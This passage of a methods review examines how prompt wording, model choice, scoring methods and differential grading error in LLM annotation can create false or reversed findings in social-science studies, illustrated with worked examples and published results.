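Reiter and colleagues express this as margins of error. With a sample of 3,000 tweets, the 95% margin for the share of offensive tweets is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Adding the variation between runs raises it to 1.6, adding the task design raises it to 11.1, and adding the choice of model raises it to 12.8. More tweets would shrink only the part due to sampling. The 12.8-point margin applies if all seven models are equally reasonable choices, so a team that had already rejected the weakest ones would face less uncertainty.

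Models also differ on choices that look easier. In the strategy study, Gemini 2.0 Flash picked business A in all 20 runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it in 15% of runs. If A always came first, a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for that business. Swapping the two descriptions and running the prompt again is an easy way to tell them apart.

### Expert roles, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

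Prompting guides often recommend giving the model an expert role, showing it worked examples and telling it to reason step by step. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested this advice on six open-weight models and four political science tasks. They fixed all the prompts in advance, so nobody could improve a favoured version after seeing its results.

None of the three techniques helped reliably. Adding "You are an expert political scientist and data annotator" to the prompt cut Llama 3.1 70B's F1 from 0.57 to 0.23 on a task about how European Parliament speeches describe the effects of climate change. Telling the same model to reason step by step raised its F1 on that task to 0.64. For DeepSeek R1, step-by-step instructions lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.47 when it judged whether news articles were positive about the economy. That model already reasons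 before it answers, and McLaren and colleagues suggest the extra instruction may have led it to revise correct judgements.

Worked examples produced the largest gain, raising DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68. Averaged across the tasks, though, the examples slightly lowered the scores of the two models that had done best without them. The models ran at their usual temperatures, between 0.6 and 1, so small differences could be noise, but the large ones probably aren't.

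Assigning the model a role can also change the question it answers. In the strategy study, replacing the investor with the founder moved the model's preference by about 16 points, and replacing the investor with an environmental activist moved it by 69. An activist might reasonably prefer a different business, so the larger shift isn't evidence of random behaviour, but it is a good reason to leave roles out of a codebook-based prompt unless the codebook requires a particular viewpoint.

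McLaren and colleagues advise testing models first and prompt styles last, because the choice of model made the most difference. They also recommend either giving the model the human coders' instructions unchanged or holding back some labelled texts, as Fang and colleagues do. Asking for accuracy made summaries broader, which is another reason to test a popular phrase before using it.

### Crude scoring and thin prompts

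Some of the measured sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 prompt templates for each. A common scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options and counts the most likely one as the model's answer, instead of using what the model writes. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", those probabilities may have little to do with what it would have written.

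Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Hua and colleagues instead had another model judge whether the written answers matched the correct one in meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Accuracy on mathematics problems varied little between templates even under conventional scoring, which already recognised equivalent expressions.

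This is strong evidence that not every change in test accuracy reflects a change in the model's answers. Parsing failures could also explain part of Liu's result, if a conversational prompt leads to a conversational reply that a script can't read. They can't explain the shifts that Reiter and colleagues found, because only one of the 756,000 responses in that study was unusable.

Accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change, as with prompt B in the small table. Human annotators checked the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was either right with every template or wrong with every template. Hua and colleagues consider that share high, and a single differing result among the 12 is enough to exclude a question from it. But the other 27% were right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of difficult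 science questions, the figure was 48%.

Brief instructions may contribute more to prompt sensitivity than crude scoring does. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) compared the full text of three codebooks from experimental economics with one-line descriptions of each category. They tested GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and a large and a small Qwen 3.5 model, all released in 2026. Changing the prompt's layout significantly altered accuracy in 12 of 48 comparisons with the one-line descriptions and in two with the full codebook. Adding or removing a role or a general description of the task made a significant difference in 18 of 36 comparisons with the one-line descriptions and four of 36 with the full codebook. Rewording the full codebook by translating it into another language and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt had no worked examples.

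The content of the prompt mattered much more. In one task, GPT-5.4 classified how many steps of strategic reasoning players showed in a voting game. It matched the human label for 47% of messages with the short prompt and 81% with the full codebook. Making it reason at length with the short prompt lowered its accuracy by 11.5 points. For a simpler task, spotting promises in chat messages, the definitions barely improved accuracy, but 21 worked examples raised it from 74% to 88%.

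This experiment is the strongest evidence that prompt style matters little, but it measured accuracy and did not measure how often labels flipped between prompts. Two prompts that are each 80% accurate can disagree on as many as 40% of the texts. Çelebi and Penczynski also kept only messages that two human annotators had labelled the same way. For the promises, the annotators had agreed with an alpha of 0.48 before this filtering, so it removed many of the messages most likely to flip. Çelebi and Penczynski describe their material as a best case, with formal definitions and a narrow vocabulary.

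The most alarming figures come mostly from small or old models, short prompts, or both. The main exception is the tweet experiment, whose prompts contained definitions and examples and whose models included GPT-5.4. A detailed codebook and a strong model should make a grader much less sensitive to style, but a team still has to measure the remaining sensitivity, particularly for a concept with unclear boundaries. A later section covers how often these differences change a study's conclusion.

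### How far people shift

Human coders react to the form of a question too. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed 44,900 human ratings that an earlier team had collected for the same 3,000 tweets, using five versions of the labelling task. None of the versions asked coders how confident they were, so the fair comparison is with the six model designs that didn't ask for confidence either. The figures are standard deviations, in percentage points, of the share of tweets given each label.

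| | Human coders | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

The models' answers shifted more than people's, but people's answers also shifted considerably. The comparison is rough because the human and model versions differed in other ways. The human figures also average over several raters, whose individual shifts can cancel out, whereas a study that uses one model gets that model's full shift. The tweet experiment changed the structure of the task but kept the wording constant, so it doesn't show whether people are steadier than models when only the wording changes.

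People's and models' answers sometimes shifted in opposite directions. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of items that people labeled offensive by 6 percentage points and raised the models' share by 2.7. Testing a prompt on human coders can therefore reveal an unclear definition, but not how a particular model will respond.

People and models tend to have trouble with the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling for 14 political science papers with 13 models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers, all using identical codebooks. The models disagreed much more on the texts that divided the humans. Clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models. If two wordings of the grader's prompt give different labels for an abstract, the team should therefore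 first check whether the codebook fails to cover that case. If it does, adding a rule would help both the grader and the expert who checks it. Choosing the wording that gives the preferred label would leave the ambiguity in place.

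## How prompt wording can create a difference between conditions

In an experiment, a confound is anything other than the factor under study that differs between the conditions and affects the outcome. If patients on a new drug attended one hospital and patients on placebo attended another, the hospital would be a confound. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this idea to experiments with language models, where an effect may come from the manipulation or from something else that changed with it. In the invented study of simplified abstracts, which is meant to measure the effect of simplification, prompt wording becomes a confound if it changes the labels of the simplified abstracts more than those of the originals, or in a different direction.

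Even a small wording effect can produce a false result if it occurs in only one condition. An effect that is the same in both conditions can be harmless, even if it is large.

### Which errors cancel

Give each text a score of 1 if the grader labels it "supports" and 0 otherwise. The score is then a sum of four parts:

Measured score = true value + prompt effect + prompt-by-condition interaction + noise

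The true value is the score a careful expert would give the same text under the same codebook. The prompt effect is how much a wording raises or lowers scores in every condition. The interaction is any further change the wording causes in only one condition. Noise is the variation between runs, which averages out over many texts.

Call the prompt effect *P* and the interaction *I*. If the team uses one prompt for everything and subtracts the average score of the originals from that of the simplified versions, it gets:

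Measured difference = true difference + (*P* − *P*) + (*I* for simplified − *I* for originals) + noise

When both conditions use the same prompt, the prompt effect cancels out of the difference between them, but the interaction remains. Similarly, a bathroom scale with a constant error still gives the right weight loss after a diet, unless it reads differently on carpet and was moved there from tiles between weighings. If each condition has its own prompt, the prompt effect doesn't cancel either, because the two values of *P* differ.

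Systematic error can be harmless. When Fang and colleagues simulated a regression of students' performance on the specificity of their goals, systematic error in the specificity scores left the slope essentially unchanged, at 0.49.

The harmful case has an exact formula. Let *Z* be 1 for a simplified abstract and 0 for an original. The slope from a regression of the true labels on *Z* is Cov(*Z*, true label) / Var(*Z*), which equals the difference between the two conditions. The team has only the grader's labels, each of which is the true label plus an error, so its slope is:

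Measured slope = true slope + Cov(*Z*, error) / Var(*Z*)

Suppose a share *q* of the texts are simplified, and the average error is *m*₁ for simplified texts and *m*₀ for originals. Then:

Var(*Z*) = *q*(1 − *q*)

Cov(*Z*, error) = *q* *m*₁ − *q*[*q* *m*₁ + (1 − *q*)*m*₀] = *q*(1 − *q*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Dividing the second line by the first leaves *m*₁ − *m*₀, so the slope is wrong by exactly the gap in average error between the conditions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) derive this for models that stand in for survey respondents in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. In their example, a model's answers are slightly too high for one political group and too low by the same amount for the other. The average error over everyone is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by the gap between the two errors.

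Differential error is error whose rate or direction differs between the conditions being compared. It can matter more than overall accuracy. In simulations from *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which a later section describes, accurate annotators with differential error produced worse estimates than a less accurate annotator with random error.

### A false finding from 2,000 abstracts

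Suppose that simplification has no effect in the invented study, so that experts would label 40% of the originals and 40% of the simplified versions "supports". The grader's sensitivity, another name for its recall, is the share of these texts that it also labels "supports". Its false-positive rate is the share of the other texts that it wrongly labels "supports". Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the share that such a grader reports:

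Reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose a single prompt, used in both conditions, has a sensitivity of 90% in each. Its false-positive rate is 5% on the originals and 15% on the simplified versions, perhaps because a sentence without its confidence interval reads more like support. The table also shows the effect of using a strict prompt for the originals and a lenient one for the simplified versions.

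| Prompt and texts | Correct "supports" | False "supports" | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt, originals | 40% × 90% = 36% | 60% × 5% = 3% | 39% |
| Shared prompt, simplified | 40% × 90% = 36% | 60% × 15% = 9% | 45% |
| Strict prompt, originals | 40% × 80% = 32% | 60% × 5% = 3% | 35% |
| Lenient prompt, simplified | 40% × 95% = 38% | 60% × 15% = 9% | 47% |

With the shared prompt, the team measures a 6-percentage-point increase in support from simplification, although the true effect is zero. The average error is −1 point for the originals and +5 points for the simplified versions, a difference of 6 points, which matches the slope formula. With separate prompts, the false effect is 12 points.

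Checking overall accuracy wouldn't reveal that the two conditions used different prompts. With the strict prompt, the model misses support in 8% of all originals and wrongly records it in 3%. With the lenient prompt, it misses support in 2% of all simplified versions and wrongly records it in 9%. Accuracy is 89% in both conditions, so a team has to compare the rates of missed and wrongly recorded support separately.

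A larger sample makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the margin of error around a number that is wrong. If the two conditions are independent samples of *n* texts each, with reported shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference is:

Standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

For the shared prompt, the results at three sample sizes would typically look like this.

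| Abstracts per condition | Reported difference | 95% confidence interval | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 points | −3.7 to 15.7 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 6 points | 2.9 to 9.1 | 0.0001 |
| 20,000 | 6 points | 5.0 to 7.0 | below 0.0001 |

A team with 200 abstracts would probably report no clear difference. With 2,000, it would report a highly significant difference, and the interval would exclude the true value of zero. The real study is paired, since each simplified text comes from one of the originals. If the two versions usually get the same label, a paired analysis gives an even narrower interval.

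The same errors can hide a real effect. Suppose simplification lowered the share of supporting texts from 40% to 32%. The shared prompt would give 39% for the simplified versions (32% × 90% + 68% × 15%), the same as for the originals, so the team would conclude that simplification has no effect.

A grader with the same error rates in both conditions can still distort the comparison. With yes-or-no labels, the size of the prompt effect depends on how many texts truly support the claim. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a grader that misses 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of incorrect ones. It reports too high a share of correct answers when the true share is below 75%, and too low a share when it is above. If its error rates are the same in both conditions, such a grader can't create a difference where none exists, but it shrinks a real one. For example,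 a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% in both conditions would turn a true difference of 10 points into 8.5.

Fiedler found a case in which differential error reversed a result. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions when their answers were checked against an answer key. Mistral Large's grades put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3), and a second grader's put it 11.5 points behind. Fiedler measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and grading quality was more similar for the two models, but both graders' marks still put Gemma 3 significantly behind, by about 4 points.

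### Rating humans and AI systems

In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, published in November 2026, Tian had seven models rate a human and an AI system from 1 to 7 on eight attributes, such as creativity and reliability. The models rated each in a separate prompt, in English and Chinese, with four templates per language. Across 6,784 responses, the human scored about half a point higher, but the gap varied by attribute. The prompts for the human and the AI system also differed by a few other words, and Tian later tested the effect of those words.

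The English templates put the word "a" before whatever the model had to rate, so the AI condition read "a AI system", a grammatical mistake that the human condition ("a human") didn't have. When Tian repeated the ratings with "an AI system", no English result changed detectably. The largest estimated change was about half a point, and with seven models the test doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

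In Chinese, the choice of word for the human changed a main result. The original prompts compared a named AI system with *rénlèi*, which can mean humankind. When Tian replaced *rénlèi* with *yí gè rén*, "a person", the human's creativity rating fell by 1.47 points, and its lead over the AI system shrank from 1.67 points to 0.2, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. No other attribute changed detectably. The lower rating is reasonable, because a typical person has created far less than humankind as a whole. Neither word is a mistake, but *rénlèi* compares a whole species with one machine, which a reader of the English results would not expect.

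Identical wording can also mean different things in the two conditions. In English, the models gave a calculator 6.67 for reliability and a human 4.48, and they rated a dog as more trustworthy than a human. Tian suggests that they may have rated each thing by the standards of its own kind. If so, "How reliable is it?" was a different question for each, and correcting the wording on one side would not help. The fourth English template used "it" for both the human and the AI system, which suits only the AI system. The human's overall lead was smallest with that template, but the pronoun may not be the reason, because the template also produced the most unusable answers in both languages.

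Tian also had the models rate the human, the AI system and four other things together in one prompt. In English, the human's lead in creativity disappeared, but the human had a large lead in moral soundness. The joint prompt also changed the instructions and the permitted length of the answer, so it's unclear which change mattered.

Repeating the same prompts would not have revealed the effect of wording. Tian split the repeated answers into two halves and calculated the gap between human and AI for each model and attribute. The gaps from the two halves correlated at 0.98. Gaps from different templates correlated at only 0.53 on average, with pairs of templates ranging from 0.34 to 0.73.

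The share of missing answers can also differ between conditions. A 12-token limit on the ratings cut off many longer replies. The small model Gemma 2 gave no usable English rating in 27% of its responses about the human and 9% of those about the AI system. If the missing answers would have differed from the rest, the two averages don't cover comparable sets of answers.

### Five ways for a confound to enter

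The invented study could acquire a confound by any of these routes.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Different prompts per condition | The team adds rules about statistics to the prompt for originals only |
| A shared prompt with errors that depend on length or style | The grader takes a short, confident sentence as support more readily |
| Tuning on one condition | The team revises the prompt until it matches expert labels for originals |
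| A treatment prompt that changes too much | The rewriting model simplifies words but also drops caveats and adds headings |
| A model update between batches | The team grades originals in June and simplified versions in September |

Researchers often give conditions different prompts by accident, as in Tian's template. They may also do so because the conditions seem to need different instructions. Simsa and colleagues, for example, gave models a detailed definition of preregistration and compared them with coders who had received a one-line question.

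Changing only a text's filename can change the score a model gives it. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Each text appeared under six filenames, such as "Document", "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_Claude", with 152 scores for every combination. The average effects were small, typically 0.1 to 0.2 points. But for one text, the gap between two filenames reached 0.85 points with Claude, nearly half the gap between its average scores for the best and worst texts.

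The direction of the effect also depended on the text. Gemini scored an exam answer 0.24 points higher when the filename named Chen instead of Sergey, but scored a book extract 0.35 points lower. Averaged over all four texts, the difference was only 0.05 points, so an average can hide a filename's effect on individual texts. Popov placed the filename inside the prompt, and a small check with uploaded files gave different results, so the exact figures may not apply to other set-ups. But if a team's files have names like "abstract_017_simplified", the grader receives the condition along with the text.

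*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing style affects language models' reviews of 504 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in a confident style and a hesitant style, with instructions not to change the scientific content. Six other models then reviewed both versions with the same prompt and consistently preferred the confident ones. Much of the effect could be a penalty for heavy hedging, because the hesitant versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The hesitant versions also scored somewhat lower on an automatic check of factual consistency, so their content may have changed a little more.

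Simplified abstracts often lose hedges such as "may", so a grader that gives higher labels to less hedged text would favour them. This is an error if the codebook defines the label by what the reported result supports. If the codebook defines it by what the text claims, the higher label measures a real effect of simplification, because removing "may" makes the claim stronger.

Layout can also affect grading. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared texts in plain prose with versions that used headings, lists and similar markup. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five model graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A model that rewrites an abstract as bullet points could still score higher because of this preference.

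Tuning a prompt on only one condition can create a difference between conditions. Suppose the expert has labelled only originals, and the grader often labels a non-significant result as support. The team adds a rule: "If the confidence interval includes no effect, choose 'unsettled'." This lowers the false-positive rate on originals from 15% to 5%. The rule doesn't help with simplified versions that omit the interval, so their rate stays at 15%. Before the change, the grader made the same errors in both conditions, so the comparison showed no difference. The improved prompt creates the 6-point difference in the worked example.

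A prompt meant to change one thing may change others. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) varied the price of 40 grocery products in prompts to GPT-4o mini, which played a customer. They then asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time and for the prices of competing products, so the treatment was no longer price alone. In a survey, people bought less as prices rose, but the simulated customers' purchases first rose and then fell.

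A language model asked to rewrite a text may also change things the prompt didn't mention. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. They added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review, changing an initial vowel to a consonant or the reverse, and it corrected the typos without being asked. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the gain would appear to come from the first letter, although the correct effect of the first letter is close to zero.

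**Model updates.** If a provider changes the model between June and September, the team's two conditions have different graders, and the team may be unable to repeat the first batch. The service that Tian used retired all seven models between 15 July and 26 August 2026, before the journal's reviews arrived. Because the models' parameters were public, Tian could download the same versions and run them elsewhere. The average gaps for the eight attributes correlated with the June results at 0.98, but individual prompts still differed by 0.35 points on average.

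### Remedies and their limits

The first remedy is to fix one prompt before grading begins and use it for both conditions. The wording, label order, output format, model version and model settings all have to be fixed. This removes the prompt effect from the comparison, but not the interaction. In the worked example, it would cut the false effect from 12 points to 6.

Grading the two conditions in one randomly mixed sequence protects against model updates, since an update partway through then affects about the same share of texts in each condition. However, the new model may still treat simplified texts differently from originals. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also recommends keeping a fixed audit set and tracking model versions. The team could, for example, grade the same 100 texts every week and check whether their labels change.

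A grader should also be blind to the condition. The team can remove filenames and any mention of simplification from the prompt, and grade each text in a separate request so that the grader can't compare the two versions. Blinding removes labels like Popov's, but the grader can still see a plain style, short sentences or a missing interval, and may be responding to those.

Gui and Toubia give the opposite advice for simulated people, which is to tell the model about the experiment. Their advice differs because a model simulating a customer has to imagine a shop, a budget and a purchase history, and explaining that only the price varies keeps it from guessing the rest. A grader already has the complete text to be labelled, so it does not need information about the condition.

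Using several prompts shows whether the result depends on one wording, provided that every prompt grades every condition. Suppose the strict and lenient prompts from the worked example each grade both sets of abstracts. For both sets, sensitivity is 80% with the strict prompt and 95% with the lenient one. The false-positive rate is 5% for one set and 15% for the other, whichever prompt is used.

| Prompt | Originals | Simplified | Difference |
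|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 35% | 41% | 6 points |
| Lenient | 41% | 47% | 6 points |

The crossed design shows that half of the 12-point difference came from comparing a strict prompt with a lenient one. The other 6 points are just as false, but the team might call them robust because they appear with both prompts. Comparing prompts can't reveal an error that they all share. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried other reviewer prompts in preliminary tests, every effect kept its direction and significance. An odd wording therefore probably didn't cause the preference for confident writing, but that doesn't make the preference any more relevant to the science. To measure a shared error, the team needs correct labels from another source for both conditions.

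The texts used for tuning should come from both conditions and stay out of the final analysis. If the expert labels 100 originals and 100 simplified versions, the team can see whether a new rule improves accuracy in only one condition. Both versions of an abstract should go into the same set, so that the prompt isn't tested on texts whose counterparts helped to shape it. A separate test set keeps tuning from inflating the accuracy estimate. It can also show that errors are unequal between conditions, but it can't correct them, and a small set may miss a gap of a few points.

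### A rephrase-only control

The team can separate the effect of simplification from that of rewriting by adding a third condition, in which a model rewrites each abstract but keeps its difficulty and length. The grader labels these versions too. If the originals score 39%, the rephrased versions 43% and the simplified versions 45%, then 4 of the 6 points between the original and simplified versions appear even when the model rewrites without simplifying.

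In *THM@SimpleText 2025*, Hofmann, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2025) included such a control in a competition on simplifying 9,160 short scientific texts by also telling models to make the texts more complex. Here are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on SARI, a word-overlap score meant to reward good simplification.

| Version | SARI |
|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 7.8 |
| Rephrased at the same difficulty | 27.5 |
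| Made more complex | 28.9 |
| Simplified, four different prompts | 20.5, 25.9, 29.3 and 32.3 |

All four simplification prompts look successful when compared with the unchanged text, but two did worse than the rephrased text, and the best beat it by less than 5 points. Making the texts harder also scored higher than rephrasing them, which Hofmann and colleagues take as a sign of a problem with the score itself.

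The simplification prompts were at a disadvantage because they told the model to change only terms another program had marked as difficult, and that program marked nothing in 3,473 texts. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano did better. Its simplified texts scored 35.3 to 39.6 and its more complex ones 32.4, but Hofmann and colleagues submitted no rephrase-only run for that model.

The control works only if rephrasing doesn't change how certain the text sounds, but Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone often changes this in scientific sentences. If the rephrased abstracts have also lost hedges, subtracting their score removes part of the change that readers of a simplified abstract would see. The team should therefore report comparisons with both the original and the rephrased version. Rephrasing also keeps the text's length, so the control does not remove errors that depend on short sentences.

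Reber and colleagues use a stricter version of the idea, in which the model rewrites each text to change the feature under study and then rewrites the result to change it back. In the film reviews, the second rewrite began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and its score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly showed that the first letter had close to no effect. The method assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under study. Simplification can easily break the first assumption. If the plain version drops a confidence interval, a model that rewrites it in technical language has to leave the interval out or make one up.

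## How often labelling choices change a study's conclusion

The previous section used invented numbers to show how a grader that made slightly more errors on simplified abstracts could turn a true effect of zero into a significant 6-point difference. To find out how often this happens in practice, Joachim Baumann and colleagues (2025) took many studies with trusted labels, labelled the same texts again with different models and prompts, and reran the statistics each time. They call the resulting wrong conclusions "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended them.

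### Testing 2,361 hypotheses twice

Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, such as judging the tone of political advertisements and deciding whether sentences in British party manifestos were economically left-wing or right-wing. Each task had five to seven prompts, and about a third of all the prompts were paraphrases written by another model. Eighteen models, from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels at a temperature of zero.

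Each of the 2,361 hypotheses was about a difference between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half grouped the texts by information in the original data, such as the party or the author's sex. The rest grouped them by whether they contained a keyword, such as "economy". For each hypothesis, the team ran the same regression with the human labels and with each set of model labels, then compared the conclusions at the 5% significance level.

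The two conclusions can differ in four ways. The examples below come from the invented study, which tests whether simplified abstracts get the label "supports" more often than the originals.

| Error | With expert labels | With the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type I, a false positive | No significant difference | Significantly more often |
| Type II, a missed difference | Significantly more often | No significant difference |
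| Type S, a wrong sign | Significantly more often | Significantly less often |
| Type M, a wrong size | 10 points more often | 16 points more often |

Type I errors are only possible when the human labels show no significant difference, and the others only when they show one. The overall risk gives the two situations equal weight:

Overall risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

GPT-4o gave a false positive for 26.3% of the hypotheses without a difference. For hypotheses with a difference, it missed the difference in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%, for a combined error rate of 36%. Its overall risk is the average of the 26.3% and 36% error rates, about 31%, which is the lowest of the 18 models.

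| Source of labels | False positive | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The smallest models did barely better overall than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences, but they produced about as many false positives as the smallest model. Random labels rarely produce false positives because their errors are unrelated to the groups. The models' much higher false positive rate suggests that their errors often differed between the groups, which is the differential error described in the previous section.

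Even when a model's labels showed a real difference in the right direction, the estimated size was often wrong. The error in size (Type M error) averaged 41% of the true effect for GPT-4o and 77% for the smallest Llama. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correct findings were within 10% of the true size.

### What raises the risk

The risk of a wrong conclusion depended heavily on the task. It was about 5% for detecting humour with the better models, but above 65% for some models on tasks such as judging the political ideology of tweets. Higher accuracy reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. In one task based on children's essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. High agreement among the human annotators didn't predict a low risk either.

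Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable. When the human labels gave a *p*-value just above 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Some of this is unavoidable, because a few changed labels can move a *p*-value from 0.06 to 0.04. But false positives also occurred when the human labels gave a *p*-value far from 0.05, so a tiny *p*-value from model labels does not guarantee that human labels would also give a significant result.

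Baumann and colleagues also ran a regression to see which factors predicted a wrong conclusion. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variance. Of that explained variance, whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 57%, the task for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10% and the F1 score for 8%. Including worked examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%.

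### Why prompts hardly matter on average but can produce almost any result

The same experiment also covered the case of a dishonest researcher who tries every model and prompt and reports only the most convenient result. The percentages show how often at least one option gave the wrong conclusion.

| Options to choose from | False positive possible | Real difference can be hidden | Real difference can be reversed |
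|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.3% |
| Seven strongest models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
| Seven strongest models, if two prompts for the same model agree | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |

These figures are consistent with the finding that prompts explain less than 1% of the explained variance, because the two results measure different things. Suppose a team tests five comparisons, none with a true difference, using five prompts. Prompt A gives a false positive on the first comparison only, prompt B on the second only, and so on. Every prompt is wrong 20% of the time, so the team's risk is the same whichever one it uses, and the prompt explains none of the variance. But every comparison has one prompt that gives a false positive. A team that picks its prompt in advance has a 20% risk on each comparison, while a team that picks after seeing the results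 can always get the one it wants.

The regression also couldn't capture the full effect of wording. It recorded only whether a prompt had examples and whether it was long or short, so two paraphrases of the same length counted as identical. It included the F1 score as a separate factor. If a better prompt reduced the risk by making the labels more accurate, the reduction counted as an effect of accuracy rather than wording.

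Baumann and colleagues write that a handful of paraphrases is enough to make virtually anything statistically significant. The 94.4% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it also depends on being free to choose among 18 models, several too small for a careful team to use. The 69.7% for the seven strongest models is closer to what a dishonest team could get past a reviewer, and it is still alarming. Requiring a second prompt to give the same result reduces it by only about 11 points, because a team with several prompts can often find two that are wrong in the same way.

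### Human labels as the definition of truth

All these rates are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which raised the average Krippendorff's alpha to 0.91. But many of the tasks had only one annotator per text, so there was no disagreement to detect. Removing the disputed texts probably also made the tasks easier for the models than they would be in a real study.

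A second problem is that the "truth" was a significance test on a sample. A comparison with *p* = 0.06 counted as having no difference, which confuses "not significant" with "no effect", as graders also do. If the model's labels gave *p* = 0.04, that counted as a false positive, even though the two estimates might be almost identical. Baumann and colleagues therefore tested whether the two estimates differed significantly. For GPT-4o, they did in 61% of the wrong conclusions. Counting only those would lower its overall risk from 31% to roughly 19%. That is probably too lenient, since a real discrepancy can go undetected in a small dataset, but it gives an idea of how much borderline cases contribute. In a separate check, the team replaced the yes-or-no truth with an estimated probability that each effect was real. This raised the false-positive rate and lowered the rate of missed differences,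 while the overall risk stayed about the same.

The results on selective reporting hold whether or not the human labels are correct. Among the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, 99.2% had at least one labelling option that also showed none, and 94.4% had at least one that showed a difference. At least 93.6% therefore had both. For those hypotheses, a researcher could have published either conclusion, and one of the two must be wrong.

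### A test with newer models and known answers

Baumann and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. The closest retest with newer models, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026), uses no human labels. Instead, it uses two tasks whose correct totals were already known. In the first, models classified each of 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots, so the true share of AI reviews should be zero. In the second, models compared what 100 people had eaten on two consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the second should have fewer calories about half the time.

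The team tried 11 set-ups on 20 models released between August 2025 and May 2026. Some set-ups changed the temperature or put ten items in one request. Others were meant to steer the model, for example by describing a diet programme as promising. The team counted a set-up as producing a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

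Four of the six newest models crossed one of these lines in at least one set-up, but only one of the six did so on the reviews. The attempts to steer the models were also fairly weak. The prompt that called the diet programme promising never raised the share above 53%. Batching had a larger effect in one case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI when it received them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when it received ten at once.

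The bar for the diet task is low, since a coin tossed 100 times comes up heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A significant result would need 59 heads. Only two of the 184 usable results reached 59%, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Most of the other "false results" could be due to chance.

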